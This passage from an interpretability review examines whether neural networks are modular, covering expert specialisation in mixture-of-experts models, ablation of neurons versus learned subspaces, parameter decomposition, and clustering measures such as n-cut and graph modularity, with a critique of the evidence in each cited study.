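The router treats different kinds of text differently. In *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), the 128 experts (of 256) that a model used most for program code received 81.3% of the routing weight on code. The 128 it used most for Wikipedia text received 38.0% of that weight, less than a random half would. Sending tokens to random experts raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.64 to 117.39, so the experts are not interchangeable.

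Researchers disagree about what this specialisation consists of. *What Gets Activated* (2026) found that only a minority of experts strongly prefer one domain. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows the geometry of the model's internal vectors and need not reflect domain expertise. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as completing legal citations. These findings are compatible if many experts specialise in operations that occur in several domains. For example, an expert that closes brackets would be active in both code and mathematics.

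Routing measures activity, though, so it needs the same check by removal as the entropy score. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) includes a good control for this check. It looks for the experts behind single facts, using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages but not in others. Switching off the experts chosen for a question disrupted the answer much more often than switching off random ones. Switching off experts chosen for a *different* question did only slightly more than random removal, so the method rarely picks experts that every question needs. In GLM-4.5-Air, removing the chosen experts made 69 of 381 facts unavailable in every language. For most facts, then, the model could still give the answer in at least one language without them.

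*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) removed neurons inside the experts instead. In six models, removing the neurons ranked highest for code reduced accuracy on two programming tests to 0.40% or less. This shows that the models need these neurons for code, but not that the neurons serve only code, because each set still included neurons shared with other domains. Ji and colleagues also removed 0.12% of the neurons in one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Its programming accuracy fell to zero, but it also lost every other ability they tested.

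The same work may help explain why Tang and colleagues got such different results from Le and Li. In three of the models, accuracy on Chinese multiple-choice tests was 46% to 77% after removing the neurons for *writing* Chinese, but 27% to 47% after removing the neurons for *answering multiple-choice questions* in Chinese. A model may not use the same set of Chinese neurons for every task.

### Frequency, difficulty and overlap

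If one value is much more common than the others, mean ablation can make a shared neuron look specific to the rare ones. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for English and −1 for Chinese, and 90% of the text is English. Its average output is 0.8. Replacing its output with this average changes the output by 0.2 on English text but by 1.8 on Chinese text, so the neuron looks specific to Chinese even though it responds equally strongly to both languages. Weighting the two languages equally when computing the average removes this bias.

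How often each value appears in training also matters, and equal test sets don't correct for it. Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in the largest LLaMA-2, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language. They suggest that the dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. Alternatively, English may be the default, and the other languages may use most of the same neurons plus some extra ones. Removing the neurons that English depends on would then harm everything, as it did in Le and Li's experiment.

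Unequal difficulty distorts comparisons along a row. In Le and Li's tests, where guessing would be right a quarter of the time, the intact model was only 12 points above chance in Vietnamese but 21 points above it in English. The same loss in points therefore means more in Vietnamese. Some languages may also be more fragile than others, so that any removal hurts them more. For two values, one can correct for both the fragility of a language and the severity of a removal by computing

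damage(1, 1) − damage(1, 2) + damage(2, 2) − damage(2, 1).

A fragile language raises one term and lowers another by the same amount, and so does a part whose removal is harmful in general. In the ratings from Tang and colleagues, the measure is 2.29 for Chinese and French but only 0.35 for French and Spanish. It hardly separates the French and Spanish neurons, even though both have large entries on the diagonal. When ablations do severe damage, *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends varying the amount removed and comparing removals that leave the model equally impaired overall.

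Finally, values can overlap with one another or with another variable. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons that Tang and colleagues found were the same, probably because the two languages share characters. Culture also varies with language, so *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) removed only the culture neurons that were not also language neurons. This had about 76.3% of the effect of removing all the culture neurons.

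Script may be the most serious confound for languages, since the models may be sorting text by its characters. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) takes this view in its title. An example from Tang and colleagues fits this view. After they removed the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model still answered a question about climbing Everest, but in a mixture of English and Chinese in Traditional characters. A cleaner test would use a language with two scripts, such as Serbian. Researchers could remove the neurons found on Cyrillic text and check whether the model can still read and write Serbian in Latin letters.

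## Does the answer depend on whether the parts are neurons or subspaces?

Yes, and for some networks the answer reverses. The experiments on languages and image classes removed sets of neurons or weights, so they could miss functions that use all the same neurons but depend on different directions, or subspaces, of a layer's activity.

### Two functions in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and serves two tasks. Task A needs a number a and task B needs a number b. Each is +1 or −1, independently of the other. The layer stores them rotated by 45 degrees, much as the earlier block mixed a noun's number and type:

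first neuron = (a + b)/√2, second neuron = (a − b)/√2.

Later layers read a as (first + second)/√2 and b as (first − second)/√2. Each neuron responds equally strongly to a and b, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity.

If we set the first neuron to zero, later layers read (a − b)/2 instead of a, and (b − a)/2 instead of b. Both readings are still correct when a and b differ. When a and b are equal, both readings are zero and the network does no better than chance, so accuracy falls to 75% on both tasks.

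We can also remove the direction (1, 1)/√2, along which the activity varies with a. This leaves b/√2 in the first neuron and −b/√2 in the second, so later layers read 0 for a and the correct value for b.

| Removed | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 75% | 75% |
| Second neuron | 75% | 75% |
| Direction of a | 50% | 100% |
| Direction of b | 100% | 50% |

The last two rows are a perfect double dissociation, which removing neurons one at a time would never reveal.

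Sometimes a rotation isn't enough to put each variable on its own axis. If the neurons output a + b and b, the activity varies with a along (1, 0) and with b along (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can align both with the axes, but a map that can also stretch and skew the space can.

### Reordering, rotating and stretching

Saha and colleagues build these cases into a hierarchy. They multiply a layer's vector h, which has D entries, by a D × D matrix Q and cut the result into three blocks:

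z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res].

The first two blocks are for the two functions. The third, the residual subspace, holds everything else the layer represents, which would otherwise have to go into one of the other two.

The kind of matrix determines what counts as a part. A permutation only reorders the entries of h, so each block is a set of neurons (unit-level modularity). An orthogonal matrix rotates the space, preserving lengths and angles (orthogonal modularity). An invertible matrix can also stretch and skew the space (linear modularity), within a limit on its condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. Every permutation is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so each level includes the one before.

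For recurrent networks with known tasks, Saha and colleagues train Q together with two linear readouts, one that must perform task A from z_A alone and one that must perform task B from z_B alone. For image and language models, they use a contrastive loss related to the one in circuit probing. This loss makes z_A similar for two inputs that share property A but differ in property B, compared with other inputs, and does the same for z_B with the properties swapped.

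To test the result in the recurrent networks, they set one block to zero at every time step, map back with Q⁻¹ and let the network continue. The double dissociation index (DDI) summarises the damage:

DDI = max(min(Δ_A, Δ_B) − max(c_A, c_B), 0).

Δ_A is the accuracy task A loses when its own block is removed, and c_A is the accuracy it loses when the other task's block is removed. In the two-neuron example, the index Δ_A − c_A is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 when removing neurons and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 when removing directions. A perfect separation scores only 0.5 because guessing is still right half the time, so the index should be compared with the highest value the task allows.

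### Recurrent networks that look mixed

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 11 tasks from Yang and colleagues (2019). They then looked at two tasks with no computation in common. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks had softplus units, whose outputs are always positive, and others had tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1.

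Yang and colleagues had compared how much each unit's activity varies during each task:

(variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B).

A unit counts as specialised if its index is above 0.5 or below −0.5. In the softplus networks, 74% of units were specialised, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. Yang and colleagues had seen the same contrast and concluded that tanh networks lack modular structure. The index supports that conclusion as long as the parts are units.

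| Parts | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Learned permutation | 0.59–0.73 | 0.08 |
| Orthogonal map | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

An answer counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so a network that responded in random directions would be right a fifth of the time. The maximum score is therefore about 0.8, and the softplus networks come close to it. Their results also show that the search for a permutation can succeed when specialised units exist, which makes the tanh networks' score of 0.08 stronger evidence that they lack such units.

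The tanh networks are less cleanly separated. An index of 0.47 could mean complete separation, where each removal lowers performance on its own task by 47 points and doesn't affect the other task, or partial separation, where each removal lowers performance by 77 points on its own task and 30 points on the other.

A second experiment gives the accuracies themselves. Ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal indicating which one to report.

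| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual subspace | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended loss is 31.4 points and the larger collateral loss is 3.6, so the index is about 0.28. It could reach only 0.37, because guessing would be right half the time. Rotations and sets of units both gave values near zero at every subspace size tried, from 2 to 50 dimensions. Only the invertible map separated the tasks. Removing the residual subspace lowered performance on each task by about 15 points, so the networks also rely on activity that is not specific to either task.

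In the same networks, being able to decode a variable from a direction did not mean that the network used that direction. Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence. It explained 77% of the variance in that strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Could the map have created the separation?

A separation is easier to find with a more flexible map, and unrestricted maps can fit almost any algorithm to a network. Saha and colleagues use linear maps, which rules out the worst cases, but parts of their procedure favour the more flexible of these.

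For the 11-task networks, the invertible map starts from a trained rotation, which starts from the ranking of units. Every 100 epochs, the procedure totals the accuracy that the two removals take from their intended tasks, and it keeps the map with the highest total. Saha and colleagues note that a more flexible map therefore can't end up worse than its starting point. By this measure, some of the rise from level to level is built in. The total ignores collateral damage, which may explain why the softplus index still fell from 0.73 to 0.70. The 0.47 for tanh also matches the best result over all the subspace sizes and condition-number limits tested. The gap between 0.37 and 0.47 is therefore weak evidence that the invertible map found something the rotation couldn't. The motion and colour networks are better evidence, because the rotation found almost nothing in them.

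Controls address the larger concern that flexibility alone produces the dissociation. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps averaged 0.261 in this set of tests. Random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.0009, so removing arbitrary subspaces of such a map does not separate the tasks. Maps trained on shuffled targets averaged 0.010, so training on arbitrary answers doesn't separate them either.

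The third control is the most convincing because it uses real tasks that the network performs well. In one pair, the first task is to compare two stimuli shown together, and the second is to compare two stimuli separated by a delay. Both need the same comparison, so no subspace should serve only one of them. The best invertible map scored only 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.000 in tanh networks. Another pair that shared the comparison scored 0.048 and 0.002. These results also rule out the possibility that the maps merely separate the inputs that identify the current task, because such maps would have separated these related tasks too.

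The evidence for separable subspaces in tanh networks is good. It comes from how the networks behave on trials held out from training after a subspace is removed, and the method fails in the cases where it should.

### Pictures and sentences

For image models, the two functions are content (what a picture shows) and style (the artistic manner). The test set combined 100 scenes with 100 styles, so each image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. Saha and colleagues found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. The style ratio is the share of same-style neighbours in the style subspace divided by their share in the content subspace. The content ratio is the share of same-content neighbours in the content subspace divided by their share in the style subspace. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The results below are for Swin-Base, an image transformer.

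| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 |

The separation is less complete than a ratio of 16 suggests. When only the nearest neighbour was counted, even the invertible map's style subspace retrieved images with the right content 69% as often as the content subspace did. In the ResNet family, both of the invertible map's ratios stayed below 1.3.

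For language models, the functions are syntax and meaning. Saha and colleagues had another language model write paraphrases of each test sentence, and sentences with the same grammatical template but different words. They scored how much better the syntactic subspace was than the semantic one at retrieving a sentence with the same template, and how much better the semantic subspace was at retrieving a paraphrase. A score of 0 means no advantage, and 1 means the other subspace never found the right sentence.

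| Model | Map | Syntax score | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Permutation | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Pythia 160M | Orthogonal | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Pythia 160M | Invertible | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | Permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Pythia 410M | Orthogonal | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 410M | Invertible | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Permutation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 XL | Orthogonal | 0.85 | 0.48 |
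| GPT-2 XL | Invertible | 0.95 | 0.79 |

(The paper's main text attributes the Pythia 410M results to GPT-2 XL. The caption of the main results table names Pythia 410M, and the appendix lists the same numbers under that model and different ones under GPT-2 XL, so the caption is right.)

The paper's abstract describes these results as dissociations under ablation, but the experiments measured retrieval. The experiments didn't remove the content subspace and test whether the model could still judge textures but no longer recognise objects. Saha and colleagues name this test as a natural next step. So far, the evidence shows that some subspaces group inputs by content and others by style, which is similar to what a partition score shows for a circuit. It doesn't show that the models use these subspaces separately, which the paper's own definition of functional modularity requires.

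Retrieval also gives invertible maps an advantage that ablation does not, because nearest neighbours depend on distances, which an invertible map can change. Some of the maps for images had condition numbers around 10,000, so the rise in the style ratio from 7.2 to 16.1 may come from rescaling rather than from functions that lie in non-orthogonal subspaces. Rescaling the axes of z can't affect the ablation test in the same way, because the ablated coordinates stay at zero and Q⁻¹ undoes the rescaling of the others.

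Saha and colleagues also ran controls here. With randomly permuted content and style labels, every kind of map stayed near chance. They also tried to separate the exact content of pictures of digits from the digit's category, which should be impossible because the content determines the category, and the method failed as expected. These controls show that the maps can't separate arbitrary pairs of variables, but not that training created the separation. Content and style are properties of the pictures themselves, so an untrained network might preserve enough of the colours and shapes to give similar ratios. Running the same search on an untrained network would settle this.

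Shared words are a further confound. Saha and colleagues represent each sentence by the average of its token vectors and acknowledge that paraphrases often share words. Sentences with the same template can also share words. Two of the paper's examples, about whales and dolphins, both contain "through", "their" and "when". A subspace that tracked such function words could do well on the syntax test without representing sentence structure.

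### Parts made of weights

A subspace of one layer's activity lies within that layer, but *parameter decomposition* splits the network's weights into parts that can each extend over many neurons, heads or layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, which treats all the weights as one long vector and divides it into component vectors. The components should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for each input. For example, one component might store the fact that the sky is blue, even if this involves neurons in several layers. Removing that component shouldn't change the output for inputs that don't involve the fact.

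The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons. But every component was as large as the whole network, which made the method very expensive. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix W into much smaller pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ.

Each piece measures how much of the direction V its input contains and outputs the direction U scaled by that amount. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

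A small trained network estimates how important each piece is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays in full, and one with g = 0 may stay, go or remain in part. The model's output should be nearly the same for every choice of the r's, so the unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination.

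This test is much stricter than removing all of them at once. Suppose one piece adds 3 to the log-odds of a word and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the log-odds unchanged, so a test that removes everything outside a circuit could classify both as unneeded. Removing only one shifts the log-odds by 3, so the stricter test counts both as important.

### Which weights does a language model need?

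Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. There are too many combinations of removals to try them all, so the 2025 method tried random ones. The new method also searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

The decomposition used 9,972 parts, of which an average of 205, about 2%, mattered at any one token position. Allowing four times as many parts barely changed the number in use, so that number doesn't simply reflect how many the researchers allowed. In a sense, this method looks for modularity without choosing functions in advance, since researchers find the parts first and then work out what each one does. But it assumes that a network uses different parts for different inputs, so it isn't a neutral test of whether the network is modular.

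Many pieces span more than one attention head. In the second layer, two pieces that are active on almost every token together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing one of them sharply reduced that attention, while removing other pieces of the same matrix had little effect. Someone who treated heads as the parts would find this function spread across several of them.

The decomposition is still only approximate. Removing unneeded pieces at random raised the model's loss on new text from 2.71 to 2.84. Keeping only the pieces with some estimated importance raised it to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The unneeded pieces are also supposed to be removable in any combination, but a search found combinations whose removal changed the model's predictions substantially. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after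 20 steps of searching and 25.3 after 160 steps.

The choice of removals matters for circuits in general, as the prompt "The princess lost her crown" shows. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* searched for the pieces responsible for this prediction, the result depended on which removals those pieces had to withstand.

| Circuit found with | Pieces | Probability of "her", circuit alone | After harmful partial removals |
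|---|---|---|---|
| No further removals | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and harmful removals | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Some of the six pieces carry the femaleness of "princess" forward, and others detect a verb that an object pronoun could follow. Alone, the six are enough to produce "her", and they give it a higher probability than the full model does. But they can't suppress the other pathways when parts of those pathways remain active. A mask trained only on what the kept weights do, as in circuit probing, can therefore miss much of what the intact model needs.

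The prompt also provides evidence about whether different values have different parts. Of the 150 pieces for "princess", 95 reappeared at the same positions in the circuit for "The prince lost his crown". The pieces that carry femaleness did not reappear, and the small circuit for "prince" produced "his" even when the prompt contained "princess". The model may treat male as the default and mark only female, as Pythia-70M may do with singular and plural.

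### When do neurons specialise?

If a function can lie along any direction, it is surprising that it ever lines up with single neurons. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) explains this by a penalty on activity. The paper studies a linear network that must store several variables and reproduce them exactly. Its neurons can't have negative activity, as real neurons can't have negative firing rates, and the best network is the one with the least squared activity and the smallest weights.

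Suppose two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, each average 0 and range from −1 to 1. A mixed neuron outputs s₁ + s₂ + b, where the baseline b must be large enough to keep the output from going negative. Two separate neurons would instead output s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1. The variables add the same amount to the average squared activity in both designs, so the designs differ only in their squared baselines. For the separate neurons, these sum to 1² + 1² = 2.

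If both variables can be −1 at the same time, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of 2, which adds 4 to the penalty, and separate neurons have a lower total penalty. If low values never coincide, so that the sum never falls below −1.2, a baseline of 1.2 is enough. This adds only 1.44, so the mixed neuron has the lower total penalty.

The general theorem covers any number of variables, including correlated ones. The best representation is modular if and only if a certain inequality holds for every possible mixture of the variables. The inequality always holds if the data contain every combination of the variables' extreme values, even if the variables are strongly correlated. Subject number and the number of the nearest noun meet this requirement, because English has all four combinations of singular and plural. If one of the four never occurred and the other three were equally common, the best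 representation would have neurons that mix the two variables.

Dorrell and colleagues also tested the idea on nonlinear networks, including one that had to report which region of an image contained a bright pixel and where in that region the pixel was. Leaving out corner combinations mixed the neurons much more than adding an equal amount of statistical dependence without removing corners. The neurons specialised only when training penalised both activity and weights and kept activity nonnegative.

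This may explain why Saha and colleagues found specialised units in softplus networks but not in tanh networks. In the linear model, rotating the activity changes neither its total energy nor the size of the weights. If activity could be negative, a mixed arrangement would therefore need no more energy or larger weights than a separate one, and nothing would favour single neurons. Tanh units can go below zero, but softplus units can't. The linear model matches those networks only loosely, because they are nonlinear and the training that Saha and colleagues describe includes no energy penalty. One could test the explanation by adding an energy penalty and checking whether specialisation increases in the softplus networks but not in the tanh networks.

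Dorrell and colleagues also describe how specialised neurons can appear to have mixed selectivity. They trained networks to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded only one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would see neurons for the third that seem to respond to both known objects. Some reports of mixed selectivity may therefore reflect a variable that nobody measured.

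## Does organising a network into clusters make it easier to interpret?

Circuit probing and the search for subspaces both start with a function and look for the part of the network that performs it. Researchers can instead start by dividing the network into clusters of strongly connected neurons, then investigate what each cluster does. If the clusters interact little, researchers can analyse each one alone, and the explanations should be shorter.

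Organising a network into clusters can greatly reduce the number of neuron subsets to search. In a layer of 64 neurons, there are 2⁶⁴ subsets that might perform a given task, about 18 billion billion. If the layer consists of four isolated clusters of 16 neurons, and the task uses only one cluster, there are 4 × 2¹⁶ = 262,144 subsets to consider.

This argument assumes that the network contains such clusters and that the clusters match functions. If every task used neurons from all four clusters, there would still be 2⁶⁴ subsets to consider. Ordinary networks have only weakly separated clusters, though training a network to form clusters can separate them almost completely. There is much less evidence that clusters match functions, even in networks trained this way.

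### Measuring separation in the wiring

To measure structural modularity, researchers treat the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as connections. The graph modularity Q is the share of connections that lie within groups, minus the share we would expect by chance:

Q = (1/M) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ), summed over pairs of neurons i, j in the same group.

M is the number of connections, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if i connects to j and 0 otherwise. Pᵢⱼ is the probability of that connection if we rewired the network at random while keeping each neuron's number of connections the same. With g equal groups, Q can't exceed 1 − 1/g.

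The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how much connection weight leads out of each group:

n-cut = Σ W(X, rest)/vol(X), summed over groups X.

W(X, rest) is the total absolute weight of the connections between group X and the other groups. The volume, vol(X), adds up all the connection weight attached to each neuron in X. Each term in the n-cut is therefore the share of a group's connection weight that goes to other groups, so a lower n-cut means the groups are better separated.

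Suppose a network has two equal groups, and 15% of each group's connections lead to the other. The n-cut is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. Since 85% of connections lie within groups, compared with 50% expected by chance, Q is 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35.

### Clusters in ordinary networks

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues divided image classifiers into 12 groups each using spectral clustering, an algorithm that finds groups with a low n-cut. Random groups would have an n-cut of about 11, because eleven twelfths of each group's weight would lead outside it. Before training, the algorithm's groups had an n-cut of 10.2 to 10.4 in the fully connected networks, so about 86% of a typical group's weight still led outside it.

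Training usually lowered the n-cut. However, uneven weights alone make a network easier to divide, so Filan and colleagues compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Fully connected networks trained with dropout often had a lower n-cut than all 50 copies. A larger convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 typically had no lower an n-cut than its copies unless training combined dropout with pruning, which removes the smallest weights. Six classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet reliably had lower n-cuts than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

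They also tested whether clusters form because different parts of the network compute different things. They trained some networks to add two digits shown side by side, modulo 10, a task that suits processing each digit separately. They trained others to identify a single digit from two pictures of it. The adding networks differed more from their shuffled copies, but their n-cuts were no lower, so support for the explanation is mixed.

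Beating shuffled copies shows that training arranged the weights, but the clusters may still be poorly separated. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured separation as

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters)/(sum of all squared weights).

Dividing neurons into k equal clusters at random gives C = 1/k. When a clustering algorithm divided a CIFAR-10 network into two clusters, C was 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. With four clusters in Pythia-70M, C was 0.24, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance. The Pythia result is only weak evidence that no clusters exist, because an algorithm that does no better than random assignment has probably missed the best division.

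Transformers are also hard to represent as graphs. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 forum post about Meta's OPT models, points out that attention connects token positions, so the graph's size depends on how many tokens one includes, and there is no obvious number to choose. The post instead compared the models' activations on news articles, research papers and code, and found no strong evidence for or against modules.

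### Do the clusters match functions?

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested what such clusters do. They removed each cluster's neurons in one layer and measured the drop in accuracy, overall and for each image class. They also generated an image that excited those neurons as strongly as possible. A strong response suggests that the neurons detect related features. For comparison, they repeated each test on 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from that layer.

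The table shows results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network. Each entry is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the result for a cluster and μ is the average for random sets. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.2 means the cluster's result was about 50% larger than μ.

| Network and images | Drop in accuracy | Range of drops across classes | Response to generated image |
|---|---|---|---|
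| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | not tested |

An unusually large number of clusters were very important, but the typical cluster was more important than a random set of neurons in only two of these networks. The clusters did not specialise in classes, since removing a cluster spread the damage more evenly across classes than removing random neurons did. Less damage overall would also narrow the range of damage across classes, but this can't explain the result for VGG-16, where removing clusters did more damage overall than removing random neurons.

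Hod and colleagues conclude that clusters specialise in features of the input. The evidence is fairly weak when the clusters come from weights. In the VGG network for CIFAR-10, the response score rose to 1.38 when they grouped neurons by correlated activity, but neurons grouped this way are easy to excite together by construction. The tests also don't show what a cluster does, so they recommend using the tests to find groups of neurons to study more closely.

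### What drives a neuron and what it affects

Grouping neurons by function is difficult because a neuron's function could mean what it responds to or what it affects. In a language model, for example, neurons A and B might respond to plural subjects, while C and D respond to the past tense. A and C might affect the choice of verb, while B and D affect words later in the sentence. Grouping these neurons by what they respond to gives the modules {A, B} and {C, D}, but grouping them by what they affect gives {A, C} and {B, D}.

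In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) found this kind of disagreement in 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits. They scored how similar each pair of neurons in a layer was, then chose the groups that maximised Q, calculated from these similarities instead of from connections. Their "upstream" measures compared how neurons respond to inputs, for example by the covariance of their activity, while their "downstream" measures compared how neurons affect the network's outputs or loss.

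Measures of the same kind usually gave similar groups, but upstream and downstream groups had little in common. They disagreed only slightly less in trained networks than in untrained ones. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that recognising digits may not have a modular solution, so the two kinds of grouping might agree better on a task with clear parts. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that neurons whose outputs group by a variable are the ones that matter for answers involving it.

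A high Q can also be misleading. Dropout raised Q more than any other form of regularisation that Lange and colleagues tried, although they had predicted that it would lower Q by spreading functions over many neurons. It raised Q because it turned neurons into near-copies of one another. Each set of copies forms a tight cluster, but the clusters reflect redundancy rather than a division into separate tasks. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable.

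Another problem with removing a cluster from a larger model is that the cluster can be too big to compare with anything. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied groups of attention heads that help models continue repeated text. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contained 443 of the 1,024 heads. Removing it eliminated 97.1% of the measured effect, while removing the same number of the remaining heads eliminated 2.9%.

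This result is less clean than it looks. The group included more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so no control made up of entirely different heads could have the same number in each layer. A control that did match the layers shared 222 heads with the group and eliminated 90.5%. The experiment therefore can't establish whether the group matters because of how its heads are connected or because of which layers they are in. In another model, GPT-Neo, removing random heads did so much damage that the paper treats the result as a caveat, not as evidence. A cluster with 43% of a model's heads would also do little to shorten an explanation.

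### Two digits and one bit

Béna and Goodman studied the relation between wiring and function more directly by building networks with known clusters and varying the connections between them. Each network has two subnetworks of 100 neurons. Every neuron connects to all the others in its own subnetwork, and the number of connections from each subnetwork to the other ranges from one to all 10,000.

Each subnetwork receives its own picture of a handwritten digit. The network must return one of the digits if both are even or both are odd, and the other digit if they differ. The subnetworks therefore have to communicate, but each needs only one bit from the other, indicating whether the other's digit is even or odd. This should give the network an especially good reason to divide its work between clusters.

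Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- They passed each subnetwork's output through five neurons, then retrained only the final connections to name one of the digits. A specialised subnetwork should allow its own digit to be named much more accurately than the other.
- They trained a mask that kept the 5% of weights most useful for naming one digit, then counted how many were in each subnetwork.
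- They compared a subnetwork's activity on pairs of inputs that shared one digit. In a specialised subnetwork, activity should stay similar when its own digit stays the same, whatever the other digit is.

For each measure, the score is (own − other)/(own + other), where "own" and "other" are the results for the subnetwork's own digit and the other digit. The table shows how specialisation depends on the connections between the subnetworks. In this design, the modularity is Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), where p is the fraction of possible connections between the subnetworks that are present.

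| Connections in each direction | Share of all connections that cross | Q | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,800 | 15% | 0.35 | Little or none |
| 1,100 | 10% | 0.40 | Begins to rise substantially by the mask measure |
| 100 | 1% | 0.49 | Begins to rise by the other two measures |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.4999 | Highest by all three measures |

A network with two groups and a Q of 0.35 may show no functional specialisation, even though that score would normally count as strong structural modularity, since Q can't exceed 0.5 with two groups. Béna and Goodman conclude that moderately modular wiring, in a brain or an artificial network, is not evidence of modular function.

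The thresholds depend on how we define specialisation. The retraining and correlation measures detect whether a subnetwork's activity reflects the other digit, not whether the network uses that information. A few hundred connections could carry the other digit's identity even if only its parity affects the answer. One could test this by removing everything one subnetwork carries about the other digit except its parity, then checking whether the network's answers change.

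The retraining score also has a lower maximum than its formula suggests. A subnetwork that encodes its own digit and the other digit's parity could narrow the other digit to four candidates, because Béna and Goodman excluded some pairs from the data. Picking one of the four at random would be correct 25% of the time, so even a network with a perfect division of labour might score only (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.6.

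### Training a network to form clusters

If very sparse connections are necessary, one could train networks to have them. Golechha and colleagues assign a layer's neurons to four equal clusters before training, then minimise

loss = prediction loss − λC,

where λ determines how strongly training favours connections within clusters. They assign the neurons arbitrarily because starting from clusters found by an algorithm gave no lasting benefit.

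Two epochs of fine-tuning separated four clusters in Pythia-70M very effectively, raising C from 0.24 to 0.97. A small transformer learned addition modulo 113 perfectly even though all its components were split into completely separate clusters. The vectors it uses to represent numbers suggest that it uses the same sine-and-cosine algorithm as an ordinary network.

The main benefit was smaller circuits. For each class of CIFAR-10 images, Golechha and colleagues removed connections from the network until only the circuit that mattered for that class remained. These circuits had 61.25% more parameters on average in ordinary networks than in clustered ones.

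Golechha and colleagues argue that deleting the weights between clusters during training cannot alone explain the clustered network's smaller circuits, because they count just 1,024 such weights among the network's 271,424 parameters. The count seems too low, since a 64 × 64 layer like the one they illustrate would have 3,072 weights between four equal clusters. But even 3,072 weights are only about 1% of the network, so their conclusion holds. Training for clusters evidently changed how the rest of the network handles each class.

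The clusters also specialised, but training for clusters did not cause this. One cluster was enough to recognise ships when the other three were switched off, and another was both sufficient and necessary for trucks, but ordinary networks showed similar specialisation when Golechha and colleagues divided them into four groups. With only 64 neurons in a layer, some classes will probably depend on one quarter of them more than on the others, however the layer is divided.

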